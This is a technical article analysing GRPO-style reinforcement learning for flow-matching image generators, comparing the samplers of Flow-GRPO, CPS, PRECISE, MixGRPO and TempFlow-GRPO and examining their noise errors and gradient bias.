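That is Flow-GRPO's schedule with a = √2. At t = 1 nothing of the image remains, so the final noise is independent of the image. Reversing this noising process gives the stochastic sampler with the same a, so its finished image is independent of the starting noise.

Independence alone doesn't require a = √2, because σ_t grows without limit as t approaches 1 for any a above zero, and in continuous time this is enough to erase the starting noise. The biased optimum described earlier, in which each starting noise keeps its share of the probability, therefore affects samplers with constant noise or none. It affects Flow-GRPO only because real samplers take finite steps and cap the noise at the beginning.

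Setting a = √2 also makes the relation between a noisy sample and its finished image the same as in the pretraining mixtures. If training with a KL penalty then makes some images more likely, the samples at each t are still mixtures of finished images and independent noise. The optimal velocity is therefore the one that flow matching would have learned from the new images, so it works at any noise level. With a smaller a, a noisy sample contains more information about its finished image than a mixture would, and in theory the optimal velocity then works only at the noise level used in training.

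In the one-dimensional example with data from N(0, 1), suppose the sampler adds no noise until t = 0.9 and follows the stochastic equation exactly from there. The correlation between the value at t = 0.9 and the finished value is 0.58 for a = 0.7 and 0.11 for a = √2. It is also 0.11 in the pretraining mixtures. With DanceGRPO's constant 0.3, the correlation is 0.94, so the value at t = 0.9 largely determines the finished value.

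### Excess noise from long steps

Suppose every training image were the same picture z. All paths from noise to z would then be straight, and a deterministic Euler step would make no error. Any error in a stochastic step has to come from its treatment of noise. After a step from t to t − Δ, the noise in the sample should have standard deviation t − Δ. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, derive the level that the Euler–Maruyama step actually produces:

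√{ (t − Δ − σ_t²Δ/(2t))² + σ_t²Δ }.

The first term is the old noise, reduced by the velocity and the correction, and the second is the fresh noise. The total exceeds t − Δ whenever σ_t is above zero. For a = 0.7 and Δ = 0.1:

| Step | Old noise | Fresh noise | Total | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From t = 0.5 | 0.351 | 0.221 | 0.415 | 0.400 |
| From t = 0.9 | 0.555 | 0.664 | 0.865 | 0.800 |

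The excess arises because the sampler computes the velocity and the score only once, at the start of each step. In continuous time, the process would begin to remove fresh noise as soon as it appeared. An Euler–Maruyama step leaves all of its fresh noise in place until the next step, so the noise added in the last step remains in the final sample.

We can extend the calculation over a whole run of equal steps, adding noise at every step except Flow-GRPO's first, to find how much noise is left in the finished picture. On a scale where the starting noise is 1, ten steps leave 0.083 for Flow-GRPO and 0.110 for DanceGRPO. Forty steps leave 0.020 for Flow-GRPO but still 0.098 for DanceGRPO, because the noise DanceGRPO adds doesn't fade near t = 0. Wang and Yu likewise find that the error near t = 0 stays large even with many steps. The calculation is also consistent with the degraded ten-step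 samples mentioned in the previous section.

Real datasets contain many pictures, but late in sampling the noisy image almost determines the clean one. The single-picture example is therefore a reasonable guide to the late steps, which cause the grain.

### Coefficients-Preserving Sampling

Wang and Yu's remedy, Coefficients-Preserving Sampling (CPS), keeps the noise at the scheduled level by construction. The velocity implies a prediction of the clean image, x̂_0 = x_t − t·v, and one of the noise, x̂_1 = x_t + (1 − t)·v. Writing t' for t − Δ, a deterministic Euler step is the same as mixing these two in new proportions, (1 − t')·x̂_0 + t'·x̂_1. CPS replaces part of the predicted noise with fresh noise:

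x_{t'} = (1 − t')·x̂_0 + t'·cos(ηπ/2)·x̂_1 + t'·sin(ηπ/2)·ε.

The squares of the cosine and the sine add up to one, so the total noise level is t' for any η between 0 and 1. The last step has t' = 0 and adds no noise. Wang and Yu took the idea from DDIM, an older diffusion sampler that also balances predicted and fresh noise.

CPS's η and Flow-GRPO's a are on different scales. At η = 0.7, CPS replaces 79% of the noise variance at every step. In a step from t = 0.5 to 0.4, it adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.356, compared with 0.221 for Flow-GRPO at a = 0.7. In their own test on the OCR task, Wang and Yu found that both samplers did best at 0.7 and that neither converged properly at 0.1. Because 0.7 means a different amount of noise in each sampler, this result doesn't show that one amount is best for both.

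CPS also changes the log-probability. The Gaussian formula divides the squared distance from the mean by twice the noise variance, which is zero at the last step. Wang and Yu drop the divisor and use −‖x_{t'} − μ_θ‖². Up to a constant, this is the log-probability for a fixed variance of one half. The ratio is therefore no longer the true policy ratio, and noisier steps have more weight in the gradient. With the original divisor, CPS failed to converge. Flow-GRPO learned faster at first when they removed its divisor too, but ended at a similar score.

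The table shows their main results. FLUX.1-schnell is a version of FLUX.1 distilled to work in about four steps. The last row compares CPS with DanceGRPO, and the others with Flow-GRPO.

| Reward | Base model | Before training | Earlier sampler | CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | FLUX.1-schnell | 21.86 | 23.39 | 23.78 |
| PickScore | FLUX.1-dev | 22.06 | 23.90 | 24.25 |
| OCR accuracy | SD3.5-M | 0.579 | 0.966 | 0.975 |
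| GenEval, with KL penalty | SD3.5-M | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| HPS v2 | FLUX.1 (version unclear) | 0.304 | 0.364 | 0.377 |

Wang and Yu evaluate without sampling noise, so the higher scores reflect what the models learned, not just cleaner test images. The gains are largest on the preference scores, which are probably more sensitive to grain than an object detector is. On GenEval, CPS learned faster but reached the same final score, and without a KL penalty it finished slightly lower, at 0.94 against 0.95.

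The size of the advantage is less certain. The faster learning may come partly from the new log-probability. In the PickScore runs, Wang and Yu also set the noise parameter to 0.9 for both samplers and used only six rollout steps for FLUX.1-dev and four for FLUX.1-schnell. Flow-GRPO normally uses 0.7 and ten steps, so its excess noise was unusually large in these runs.

### The uncertainty that CPS removes

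Zou and colleagues agree that Flow-GRPO adds too much noise, but they object that CPS loses the differences between the images that could have produced x_t. CPS continues from the prediction x̂_0, which is an average over those images, and adds mostly new noise. In the simplest case, where η = 1 and the step is very short, the CPS sample is (1 − t')·x̂_0 + t'·ε, while a correct sample would contain an actual image x_0 in place of the average. The covariance of the CPS sample is therefore too small by (1 − t')² times the average covariance of x_0 given x_t.

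A deterministic step also uses averages, but it changes their proportions only slightly, and its error vanishes as the steps get shorter. CPS replaces the same share of the noise however short the step is. In the example with data from N(0, 1), a CPS step at t = 0.5 with η = 0.7 would reduce the variance from 0.500 to 0.463 even if its length were zero. Adding steps therefore doesn't remove the error. Zou and colleagues demonstrate this with points on two rings that carry equal probability. CPS put too many samples on the inner ring, and the outer ring's share did not approach one half even with 1,280 steps.

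The error persists because each step replaces a fixed share of the noise. Wang and Yu also describe a variant whose fresh noise shrinks with √Δ, and they show that Flow-GRPO's update is the first-order approximation of this variant. The variant would avoid the persistent error, but they chose the fixed share to get more varied samples.

### The PRECISE sampler

The sampler that Zou and colleagues propose, PRECISE, has the same form as CPS but makes the share depend on the step:

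x_{t'} = (1 − t')·x̂_0 + t'·ρ·x̂_1 + t'·√(1 − ρ²)·ε, with ρ = (t'(1 − t) / (t(1 − t')))^(η²/2).

Here ρ is the fraction of the predicted noise that the sampler keeps, not a policy ratio, and η has the same scale as Flow-GRPO's a. As the step gets shorter, ρ approaches 1 and the sampler replaces less noise. At the first step, which starts at t = 1, ρ is 0 and the sampler replaces all the starting noise without needing a cap. Zou and colleagues derive the rule by holding x̂_0 constant during the step and solving the stochastic equation exactly. Euler–Maruyama holds the velocity and the score constant, although both change as soon as the sampler adds noise.

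The next table shows each rule applied to one step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4, first with all data at one point and then with data drawn from N(0, 1).

| Step | Noise level, data at one point | Variance, data from N(0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Euler–Maruyama, a = 0.7 | 0.415 | 0.501 |
| Euler–Maruyama, a = 1.5 | 0.506 | 0.525 |
| CPS, η = 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.432 |
| PRECISE, η = 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.460 |
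| Correct value | 0.400 | 0.520 |

PRECISE is exact when all the data lie at one point. For spread-out data it also loses variance, and in this example Euler–Maruyama with the same noise comes closer to the correct variance. PRECISE's loss vanishes as the steps get shorter. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is weaker when many different images remain possible.

They therefore tested the approximation on SD3.5-M, with ten steps and η = 1.5, against a reference that split each step into 400 smaller ones. The average error per coordinate after a single step was 0.048 for PRECISE and 0.485 for Euler–Maruyama. PRECISE was closer to the reference in all 64 comparisons (eight steps from each of eight trajectories), although its advantage shrank towards the end of sampling. The approximation therefore works much better for this model than the example with spread-out data suggests.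 But the test used more than twice Flow-GRPO's usual noise, so Flow-GRPO's error is smaller in practice.

For the training comparison, Zou and colleagues gave each sampler its default noise level and trained SD3.5-M on rewards from PickScore, HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. They used ImageReward only as a check. They also trained FLUX.2 Klein, a newer 4-billion-parameter model from Black Forest Labs.

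| Model and rollout | Score | DanceGRPO | Flow-GRPO | CPS | PRECISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, 10 steps, 3,000 iterations | PickScore | 22.428 | 23.242 | 23.670 | 23.745 |
| SD3.5-M, 10 steps, 3,000 iterations | ImageReward | 1.350 | 1.627 | 1.607 | 1.615 |
| SD3.5-M, 30 steps, 1,000 iterations | PickScore | 22.237 | 23.227 | 23.288 | 23.421 |
| SD3.5-M, 30 steps, 1,000 iterations | ImageReward | 1.082 | 1.528 | 1.542 | 1.548 |
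| FLUX.2 Klein, 20 steps, 1,000 iterations | PickScore | not run | 22.591 | 22.486 | 22.791 |

On SD3.5-M, PRECISE needed 13.1% to 53.2% fewer iterations to reach the best score of earlier methods on each training reward. With single-reward training and ten steps, it also led narrowly, scoring 0.980 on GenEval against 0.972 for CPS and 0.969 for Flow-GRPO.

CPS beats Flow-GRPO on PickScore by 0.43 with 10 steps but by only 0.06 with 30, and it comes last on FLUX.2 Klein with 20 steps. The theory predicts such a pattern, because Flow-GRPO's excess noise shrinks as steps get shorter while the error of CPS does not. The pattern is only suggestive, since the number of iterations and the model also differ between these comparisons. With 10 steps, PRECISE gains only 0.075 over CPS, so avoiding excess noise seems to matter more in rollouts with few steps than sampling from exactly the right distribution.

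These results need some caution, partly because Zou and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Their small error margins come from evaluating the same trained model repeatedly. Flow-GRPO still scored highest on ImageReward, the check at ten steps. They also mention noise artefacts in Flow-GRPO's pictures after training, which suggests that they evaluated each model with its own stochastic sampler. If so, some of the lead comes from cleaner test pictures. In a further experiment, they started from DanceGRPO and tried to separate the effect of the schedule from that of the step rule. A better step rule added 0.826 to PickScore and a better schedule added another 0.491, but both changes also raised the noise level, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either.

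### CPS with only a few stochastic steps

*MixGRPO* (2025) includes a test of CPS in a hybrid sampler, with noise at four of 25 steps. Both versions trained FLUX.1-dev for 300 steps on PickScore, ImageReward and HPS-v2.1 together:

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS-v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.2265 | 1.088 | 0.3126 |
| Hybrid with SDE steps | 0.2344 | 1.590 | 0.3648 |
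| Hybrid with CPS steps | 0.2382 | 1.645 | 0.3692 |

CPS scores higher on all three rewards, but training optimised them, so none is an independent check. Its lead on ImageReward is 0.055. The main run in *MixGRPO*, which used ordinary SDE steps and added UnifiedReward as a fourth reward, reached 1.629, so a change of rewards alone can make a difference of similar size. The printed CPS formula also differs from Wang and Yu's and would not keep the noise at the scheduled level, so there is some doubt about which version was tested.

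A hybrid probably needs CPS less than Flow-GRPO does. In the example with a single picture, a deterministic step from t to t' shrinks all the noise in the sample, including any excess, by the factor t'/t. If deterministic steps continue to t = 0, no grain remains. With the usual settings in *MixGRPO*, at least ten deterministic steps follow the noisy ones throughout a 300-step run. The excess noise can still cause errors in the network's predictions while it is present, but most of the visible grain should disappear before the reward model scores the picture.

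## Mixing deterministic and stochastic steps in one trajectory

The hybrid in that test, which added noise at four of 25 steps, is an example of mixed sampling. A mixed sampler applies the stochastic update derived earlier at a chosen set S of steps in a trajectory. At the remaining steps it sets σ_t to zero, which makes them deterministic Euler steps.

The loss includes policy ratios only for the steps in S. S is usually a block of consecutive steps, called the window. If the window covers the whole trajectory, the method is the same as Flow-GRPO.

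### Training fewer steps, or taking fewer steps

DanceGRPO can also save computation by training on a random subset of the steps, but it adds noise at every step, whereas mixed sampling adds none at the untrained steps. In *MixGRPO*'s comparison on FLUX.1-dev, the official DanceGRPO configuration trains 14 of 25 steps. The noise at the other 11 still changes the finished picture and therefore its reward, so the advantage partly reflects noise that the update ignores.

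Liu and colleagues save computation by using a rollout of only ten steps, but every step is stochastic and trained. The longer steps also increase the discretisation errors described in the previous section. Mixed sampling doesn't change the number or length of the steps, so developers can combine it with a shorter rollout, as *MixGRPO* does for SD3.5-M.

| Method | Sampling steps | Stochastic steps | Trained steps |
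|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO, SD3.5-M | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DanceGRPO, FLUX.1-dev | 25 | 25 | 14 |
| MixGRPO, FLUX.1-dev | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| MixGRPO, SD3.5-M | 10 | 4 | 4 |

### MixGRPO's objective and settings

Researchers at Tencent's Hunyuan group and Peking University developed MixGRPO. It generates 12 images for each prompt and maximises Flow-GRPO's objective, but averages over the steps in the window, (1/|S|) Σ_{t∈S}, instead of all steps, (1/T) Σ_t. The paper gives two versions of the KL penalty. Its general formulation compares the current model with a reference model, while the final objective compares it with the model that generated the current batch. A fixed reference would keep the model close to its pretrained state for the whole run. The penalty in the final objective resets to zero at each iteration, so it limits how far the model moves within an iteration but cannot stop gradual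 drift across iterations.

In the main runs on FLUX.1-dev, the noise level a is 0.7. The window covers w = 4 steps, starts at the beginning of the trajectory and moves forward by s = 1 step every τ = 25 iterations. The steps are shorter near t = 1 because MixGRPO applies a time shift of 3. The usual formula for this shift, from the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, maps an evenly spaced time u to t = 3u/(1 + 2u). *MixGRPO* gives t/(1 − 2t) instead, which must be a mistake because it is infinite at t = 0.5. The times below use the usual formula.

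### One prompt through one iteration

Suppose the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk, watercolour" comes up in iteration 130. The window has moved five times by then and covers steps 6 to 9.

1. The trainer saves a copy of the current weights as the old policy and draws one array of Gaussian noise. All 12 images start from this array.
2. Steps 1 to 5 are deterministic. The 12 trajectories are therefore still identical when they reach the window, at t = 0.92.
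3. In steps 6 to 9, each trajectory receives its own noise. The trainer stores the noisy images before and after each step. By the end of the window, at t = 0.84, there are 12 different noisy images.
4. Steps 10 to 25 are deterministic again and turn these into 12 finished lighthouses. Any difference between them comes from the noise in the window.
5. HPS-v2.1, PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward score each picture. The trainer computes a separate advantage for each reward, adds the four and clips the sum to between −5 and 5. In a group of 12, no single score can be more than about 3.3 standard deviations from the mean, so an advantage reaches the limit only if several rewards agree.
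6. The trainer runs the current network again at the four stored window steps of each picture, computes the policy ratios and takes the gradient of the objective.

The rollout takes 12 × 25 = 300 forward passes, and the training phase takes 12 × 4 = 48 more, with gradients. The pseudocode in *MixGRPO* updates the weights after every trained step of every picture, but the paper's description of its experiments says that the trainer accumulates gradients over three pictures at a time, which gives four updates per iteration. The ratios and the clipping therefore begin to have an effect at the second update.

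Each of the 32 GPUs processes one prompt at a time. This presumably means 32 prompts per iteration, which matches the 9,600 prompts reported for a run of 300 iterations.

In such a run, the window makes 11 moves that affect training and finishes at steps 12 to 15, so steps 16 to 25 are never stochastic and never trained. With the usual time shift, the trained steps cover only t = 1 to t = 0.67. The window would need 525 iterations to reach the last four steps.

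*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu et al.) justifies the design by saying that the model needs to improve only within the current window and can use what it has already learned at the other steps. The loss does cover only the window, but all steps share one set of weights. An update computed at t = 0.9 therefore also changes the velocity at t = 0.3, outside the window, where the loss contains no policy ratio or KL penalty. Any harm there affects training only if it lowers the reward of images generated later.

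### Shared starting noise and a common window

MixGRPO starts every image in a group from the same noise, so that variation comes only from the window. Reward differences caused by the starting noise would only add error to the gradient, because training cannot make favourable noises more common. In Flow-GRPO's published code, users can choose whether images for the same prompt share their starting noise. Liu and colleagues added this setting, `same_latent`, on 28 July 2025.

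Sharing the noise also has a drawback. If the starting array leads to a poor composition and the window comes too late to change it, all 12 pictures have that composition, and the group contains no better alternative for the model to learn from. *MixGRPO* varies the window and the solver in its ablations but not the shared noise, so they don't measure how much sharing the noise contributes.

All images in a group also share the same window, which makes their rewards easier to compare. An early window usually changes images more than a late one, so a group with mixed windows would combine large and small effects in one standard deviation. *MixGRPO* calls the shared window essential for an unbiased advantage estimate, which overstates the case. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the noise in the image's own trajectory.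 The mean reward of the other images meets this condition even if their windows differ. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does introduce some bias, but it does so with a shared window too.

### Why the marginals survive the switch

In theory, switching from deterministic to stochastic steps and back does not change the marginals. Suppose the stochastic steps run from t = t_a down to t = t_b. The supplement to *MixGRPO* proves the result in three parts. From t = 1 to t_a, the mixed sampler and the deterministic sampler are the same, so they reach t_a with the same distribution. Between t_a and t_b, the Fokker–Planck equation gives the same change in density for both, so they also have the same distribution at t_b. From there, they follow the same equation to t = 0.

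The earlier derivation for a general σ_t implies this result. It matches the two density equations separately at each time, so σ_t can be any function of t, including one that is zero outside the window. The jump in σ_t at the window's edges is not a problem because the density remains continuous there.

Like that derivation, the proof assumes continuous time, an exact score, and a velocity that matches the marginals it generates. It also requires the starting noise to vary, so a group that shares its starting noise is not a sample from the model's full distribution for the prompt. In the one-dimensional example with data from N(0, 1), with the window from iteration 130 and a = 0.7, a starting value z leads to finished values with mean 0.82z and variance 0.32. Across all starting values, these means have variance 0.68, which brings the total variance back to 1. So the marginals are correct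 over many groups, but each group covers only part of the distribution.

Reward training eventually breaks the premise about the velocity, as it does for Flow-GRPO. The distribution of finished pictures can then depend on where the window is, even if the weights stay fixed. This effect may be small in practice. In an earlier example, subtracting a constant c from the velocity raised the average finished value by 1.25c without noise and by 1.33c with noise throughout. With MixGRPO's window at any position it reaches in 300 iterations, the average rises by 1.24c to 1.25c. In this simple case, a model trained with mixed sampling would behave almost identically under the deterministic sampler. The calculation assumes exact integration, so it does not cover errors from finite steps.

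### Conflicting conventions in the MixGRPO paper

The paper's time convention is inconsistent, so anyone implementing the method has to correct it. The definition of the window and the pseudocode number time from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image. The formulas for the score and σ_t, and the supplement's derivation of a faster solver, assume the opposite, with t = 1 as pure noise. Combining them as written would make the score formula divide by zero at the first step. The noise would also start at zero and grow towards the end of sampling, although it is meant to be strongest at the start.

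The paper also uses "high-SNR" and "low-SNR" inconsistently. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is low at the start of sampling and high at the end, and the main text accordingly describes the window as moving from low-SNR to high-SNR steps. The supplement describes generating images with the trained model for the first part of the trajectory and the original model for the rest. One sentence there assigns the trained model to the low-SNR steps, but a later one calls the same early steps high-SNR. In the convention used here, the window starts near t = 1, where SNR is low, and moves towards t = 0.

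### Flow-GRPO-Fast

Liu and colleagues describe a second design, Flow-GRPO-Fast, in the README of their code repository. For each prompt, the sampler follows one deterministic trajectory to a randomly chosen step. There it adds different noise to produce a group of images, then completes each of them deterministically. Only one or two steps per trajectory are stochastic, and training uses only those steps.

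The deterministic steps before the branch need to run only once for the whole group. MixGRPO's images also share these steps because they start from the same noise, but its pseudocode computes them separately for each image. In iteration 130, computing the first five steps once would reduce the rollout from 300 forward passes to 245. The saving is larger when the branch comes later.

The main remaining differences are the size and movement of the window. Flow-GRPO-Fast trains one or two steps at a random position, whereas MixGRPO trains four and moves the window forward on a schedule. Later versions of the Flow-GRPO code make the two designs even more alike. *LaDi-RL* (2026), a paper on reasoning with latent diffusion, explains the two settings involved. One sets the number of consecutive stochastic steps, and the other sets the range in which a window of that length may start. A shared trajectory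 before the window also requires shared starting noise.

According to the README, with PickScore as the reward, training two steps worked better than Flow-GRPO's ten, and training one step worked slightly worse. In the changelog, the two-step version is only "comparable" to Flow-GRPO. The evidence is a set of reward curves over training epochs, which is enough to conclude that two steps can be enough for this reward, but not that they are reliably better than ten. Flow-GRPO-Fast also needs a relatively small clipping range, according to the README, or training may crash.

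The *MixGRPO* repository dates the release of the paper and code to 30 July 2025, and the Flow-GRPO changelog lists Flow-GRPO-Fast on 31 July. Liu and colleagues credit the idea of training only a few steps mainly to Ziyang Yuan, in discussions they date to early June, almost two months before MixGRPO's release. They do not claim in the README that MixGRPO took the idea from those discussions, and the two groups may well have reached it independently.

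Other groups soon used similar designs to find out how much each step contributes to the reward. In August, *TempFlow-GRPO* (2025) added noise at a single step of an otherwise deterministic trajectory. In October, *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) also used a shared deterministic start, one stochastic step and a deterministic finish, and repeated this with the branch at several different steps.

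### Mixed sampling in training libraries

In their README, Liu and colleagues now recommend speeding up Flow-GRPO with the window mechanism of Flow-GRPO-Fast or MixGRPO, along with CPS and training without guidance. General training libraries have also adopted mixed sampling. Flow-Factory, which Ping and colleagues published in February 2026, treats MixGRPO and Flow-GRPO-Fast as one method with one or two stochastic steps. This describes the sampler reasonably well but leaves out MixGRPO's larger window and its schedule. Flow-Factory also offers CPS through the setting that switches between noise schedules. The Flow-Factory paper's experiments reproduce ordinary Flow-GRPO and two methods that don't need stochastic steps, so they don't independently test mixed sampling.

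The library verl-omni supports mixed sampling for Qwen-Image, an open text-to-image model. According to the library's documentation page *Mix-GRPO* (2026), MixGRPO reuses Flow-GRPO's advantage calculation and loss unchanged. The implementation only has to choose the window and set the noise to zero outside it. The library's ordinary Flow-GRPO trainer also has settings for the size and range of the window.

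The table compares the library's default recipe with the main FLUX.1-dev runs in *MixGRPO*.

| Setting | What it controls | verl-omni recipe | *MixGRPO* |
|---|---|---|---|
| `num_inference_steps` | Sampling steps | 10 | 25 |
| `sde_window_size` | Window size w | 2 | 4 |
| `sde_window_range` | Where the window may lie | First 5 steps | Whole trajectory |
| `sample_strategy` | Random or progressive window | Random | Progressive |
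| `iters_per_group` | Iterations at each position, if progressive | Not used | 25 |
| `noise_level` | Amount of noise | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| `sde_type` | Ordinary SDE step or CPS | SDE | SDE |

With these defaults, verl-omni's version of MixGRPO is closer to Flow-GRPO-Fast than to the method in the MixGRPO paper. Even the progressive option moves the window by its full size, so successive positions don't overlap. MixGRPO moves a four-step window one step at a time, so it trains most steps at four successive window positions. The default recipe never trains the last five steps, and MixGRPO's own 300-iteration runs don't cover the whole trajectory either, although the documentation describes the moving window as covering every part of it during training.

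Numerical precision is one reason to keep the window in the early, high-noise steps. Liu and colleagues observe that log-probabilities differ more between rollout and training at low-noise steps, where the formula divides by a small variance. The problem is worse for models such as FLUX, which need the less precise bf16 number format to produce valid images. Liu and colleagues report better results for these models when training only the high-noise steps.

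verl-omni's *MixGRPO Trainer* (2026), updated in June 2026, provides a complete example that trains Qwen-Image on text rendering with four GPUs. The reward comes from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a general model that reads images and text. Developers can therefore try mixed sampling with little new code, but the example does not compare the result with training on every step.

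## What confining randomness does for credit

Mixed sampling saves computation by training fewer steps. *MixGRPO* predicts that it also improves the learning signal, giving more focused gradient updates and faster convergence. This prediction concerns credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many decisions made a result good or bad. GRPO gives every trained step the advantage of the finished picture, so it can separate good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many pictures.

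### The argument for confining noise

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The images in a group start from the same noise and follow the same velocity, so they differ only through the noise injected in the window.
2. The reward depends only on the prompt and the finished image, so the noise in the window causes every difference in reward within the group.
3. The gradient should therefore go to the steps in the window.

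Both premises hold for MixGRPO, provided the scorer always gives the same image the same score. They make comparisons within a group cleaner, and a small linear example shows roughly how much.

Suppose the noise at each random step is a single number ε_k from N(0, 1), and the reward over w random steps is R = ε_1 + … + ε_w. The reward has standard deviation √w, so each step's noise has a correlation of 1/√w with the reward. The trainer estimates one step's effect by multiplying each image's advantage by that step's noise and averaging the products. With n images, the standard error of this average is √((w + 1)/n) times the true value.

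| Random steps w | Correlation of one step's noise with the reward | Standard error with 24 images |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 104% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 68% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 46% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 29% |

With 25 random steps, the noise from the other 24 hides most of each step's effect. With one random step, the only remaining error comes from the small number of images.

The example assumes that the reward is linear in the noise, that all steps contribute equally and independently, and that the images share their starting noise. If the starting noise varied and mattered as much as one step, the correlation for a single random step would fall from 1 to 0.71. Real steps don't contribute equally, so the correlation would be higher than 1/√w for some steps and lower for others.

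Confining the noise also has a drawback, because a group then provides no information about the steps outside its window. Measuring all 25 effects with an error of 10% would take 2,600 images if every step were random, and 5,000 if the steps were tested one at a time with 200 images each. These totals treat the noise at each step as a single number, but real noise has many coordinates. With D coordinates per step and a window of w steps, the number of images needed is proportional to 25D + 25/w. An SD3.5-M latent has 65,536 coordinates, so the window size makes almost no difference to the total.

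In this model, confining noise concentrates the information from each image in the steps that the trainer updates, so the trainer needs fewer training passes for the same accuracy. It does not extract more information from each image. The many coordinates also make the estimate from any one group very poor. With 24 images and one random step, the error is about 50 times the signal. Training can still work because it averages over many groups and each weight affects many coordinates.

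### The gradient that the window leaves out

The premises explain why images in one group differ from each other, but they do not imply that the gradient should go only to the window. Training is meant to raise the average reward, which also depends on the deterministic steps, because they use the same weights. *TempFlow-GRPO* states as a theorem that, with noise at a single step, both the variance in reward and "all parameter-dependent improvements" come from that step. The claim about variance is correct for images that share their starting noise, but the claim about improvements is not.

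The following derivation is our own. Take a sampler with one weight θ and two steps. The first step is stochastic and the second deterministic:

x' = θ + σε, then y = θx', with y as the reward.

The average reward is θ², so its true gradient is 2θ. A trainer with only the first step in its window uses the gradient of log p(x'), which is ε/σ, and obtains

E[y·ε/σ] = E[(θ² + θσε)·ε/σ] = θ.

The missing term is the average over x' of the rate at which y changes with θ in the second step, with x' held fixed. Generating more images does not recover this term, because leaving it out causes bias rather than sampling error. Subtracting the group mean doesn't help either.

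In this example the window gradient has the right sign. If the second step is instead y = x' − 3θ, the average reward is −2θ, so training should lower θ, but the window estimate is +1 and training raises it. Each update then lowers the rewards of all later images by the same amount on average. Because the advantage subtracts the group mean, it doesn't reflect this drop, and the next update raises θ again.

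The window gradient leaves out the deterministic steps, so it would still be biased even if every advantage perfectly measured an image's standing in its group. *MixGRPO* claims that its shared window gives unbiased advantages, but those would not remove this bias.

*MixGRPO* defines its decision process over the window alone, which amounts to treating the deterministic steps as a fixed part of the environment, like the reward model. The window gradient is unbiased for this narrower problem, before clipping and normalisation. But the update also changes the deterministic steps, so the environment does not stay fixed.

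Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) nearly make this point in *Reward Score Matching*. They observe that keeping only some steps stochastic "changes the underlying stochastic control problem", whereas drawing more samples at a step only reduces the estimate's variance.

### How large the omission is

The one-dimensional example from earlier sections, with data from N(0, 1), gives a sense of the possible size. Subtracting a constant c from the velocity at every t raised the average finished value by about 1.25c. For MixGRPO's window in iteration 130, which runs from t = 0.92 to t = 0.84, this total divides as follows:

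| Part of the trajectory | Contribution to the average finished value | In the window gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic steps before the window | 0.07c | No |
| Stochastic steps in the window | 0.10c | Yes |
| Deterministic steps after the window | 1.08c | No |

If the reward is the finished value, the window gradient is about 8% of the full gradient. A higher learning rate can compensate for the small size. The update still goes in the right direction because all three parts have the same sign here.

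In a real network, the size of the problem depends on how much the sampling steps rely on the same weights. If the network used separate weights for each time, the window gradient would be complete for the weights used in the window, and the others would be trained when the window reached their steps. The constant c is the opposite extreme, a weight that acts identically at every step. Image models lie somewhere between, and the reward gains of MixGRPO and Flow-GRPO-Fast suggest that updates for one part of the trajectory usually do little harm to the others.

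However, *MixGRPO* gives a reason to expect some harm. It argues that early steps shape the overall structure of an image and late steps shape the details, so their gradients conflict when a trainer optimises all the steps together. Restricting the loss to a window of steps removes this conflict from the gradient, but the steps share weights, so an update that improves the layout could still damage the details.

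Moving the window can make up for the omission. If the second step of the first example is stochastic instead of the first, so that x' = θ and y = θx' + σε, the window gradient is again θ. The gradients from the two windows add up to the true gradient, 2θ. A window that covers every step equally often should roughly follow the full gradient over time, as long as the weights change little between visits. Flow-GRPO-Fast's randomly placed windows come close to this if they cover the whole trajectory. MixGRPO's 300-iteration runs never reach the last ten steps, so its gradient omits their direct contribution.

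DanceGRPO avoids the problem differently, by making every step stochastic and training on a random subset of them. Training on a random 14 of 25 steps gives, on average, 14/25 of the full gradient, in the same direction. The estimate is noisier, but it is not biased toward any part of the trajectory.

### Credit is still uniform inside a window

A window with several steps has the same credit problem as a full stochastic trajectory, on a smaller scale. *MixGRPO* gives all four steps in its window the same advantage. Suppose that in the linear example the noises at these steps are +2, −1, 0 and 0. The sum is +1, so the picture scores above average, and training makes all four steps more likely, including the second, which lowered the reward. Such errors average out over many groups, but they slow learning.

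To give each step separate credit, the sampler can make only one step random at a time, so that the final reward measures the effect of that step. Alternatively, it can keep every step random and estimate the reward before and after each one.

### TempFlow-GRPO

TempFlow-GRPO branches from a deterministic path, as Flow-GRPO-Fast does, and adds noise only at the branching step. It repeats this at every step of the trajectory, so each step has its own rewards and advantages. The omission described above therefore largely averages out.

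For each prompt, the default setup uses four starting noises with six branches each, for a total of 24 images, the same group size as Flow-GRPO. The method compares each image only with the five others that share its starting noise, so differences between starting noises don't affect the advantages. *TempFlow-GRPO* calls these six images a seed group. In tests of other splits, more starting noises helped early in training, and more branches gave better results later.

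The second component is a weight for each step. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, the gradient of a step's log-probability is proportional to √(Δ(1 − t)/t). For steps of equal length, this factor is nine times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, so late steps get much more weight than early ones. TempFlow-GRPO multiplies each step's loss by the size of its noise, σ_t√Δ, scaled so that the average weight is 1. This leaves a factor proportional to Δ, which is the same for all steps of equal length.

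*TempFlow-GRPO* justifies the weight by the greater room for exploration at noisy steps. Its derivation also allows another explanation, that the weight brings the update closer to the true gradient of the average reward. If the noise is small, the reward is approximately linear in it, and the standard deviation of the rewards at a branch is σ_t√Δ·‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the noisy image after the step. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so a step that barely affects the reward gets advantages as large as one that strongly affects it. Multiplying by σ_t√Δ cancels the same factor in the standard deviation, leaving only the division by ‖g‖.

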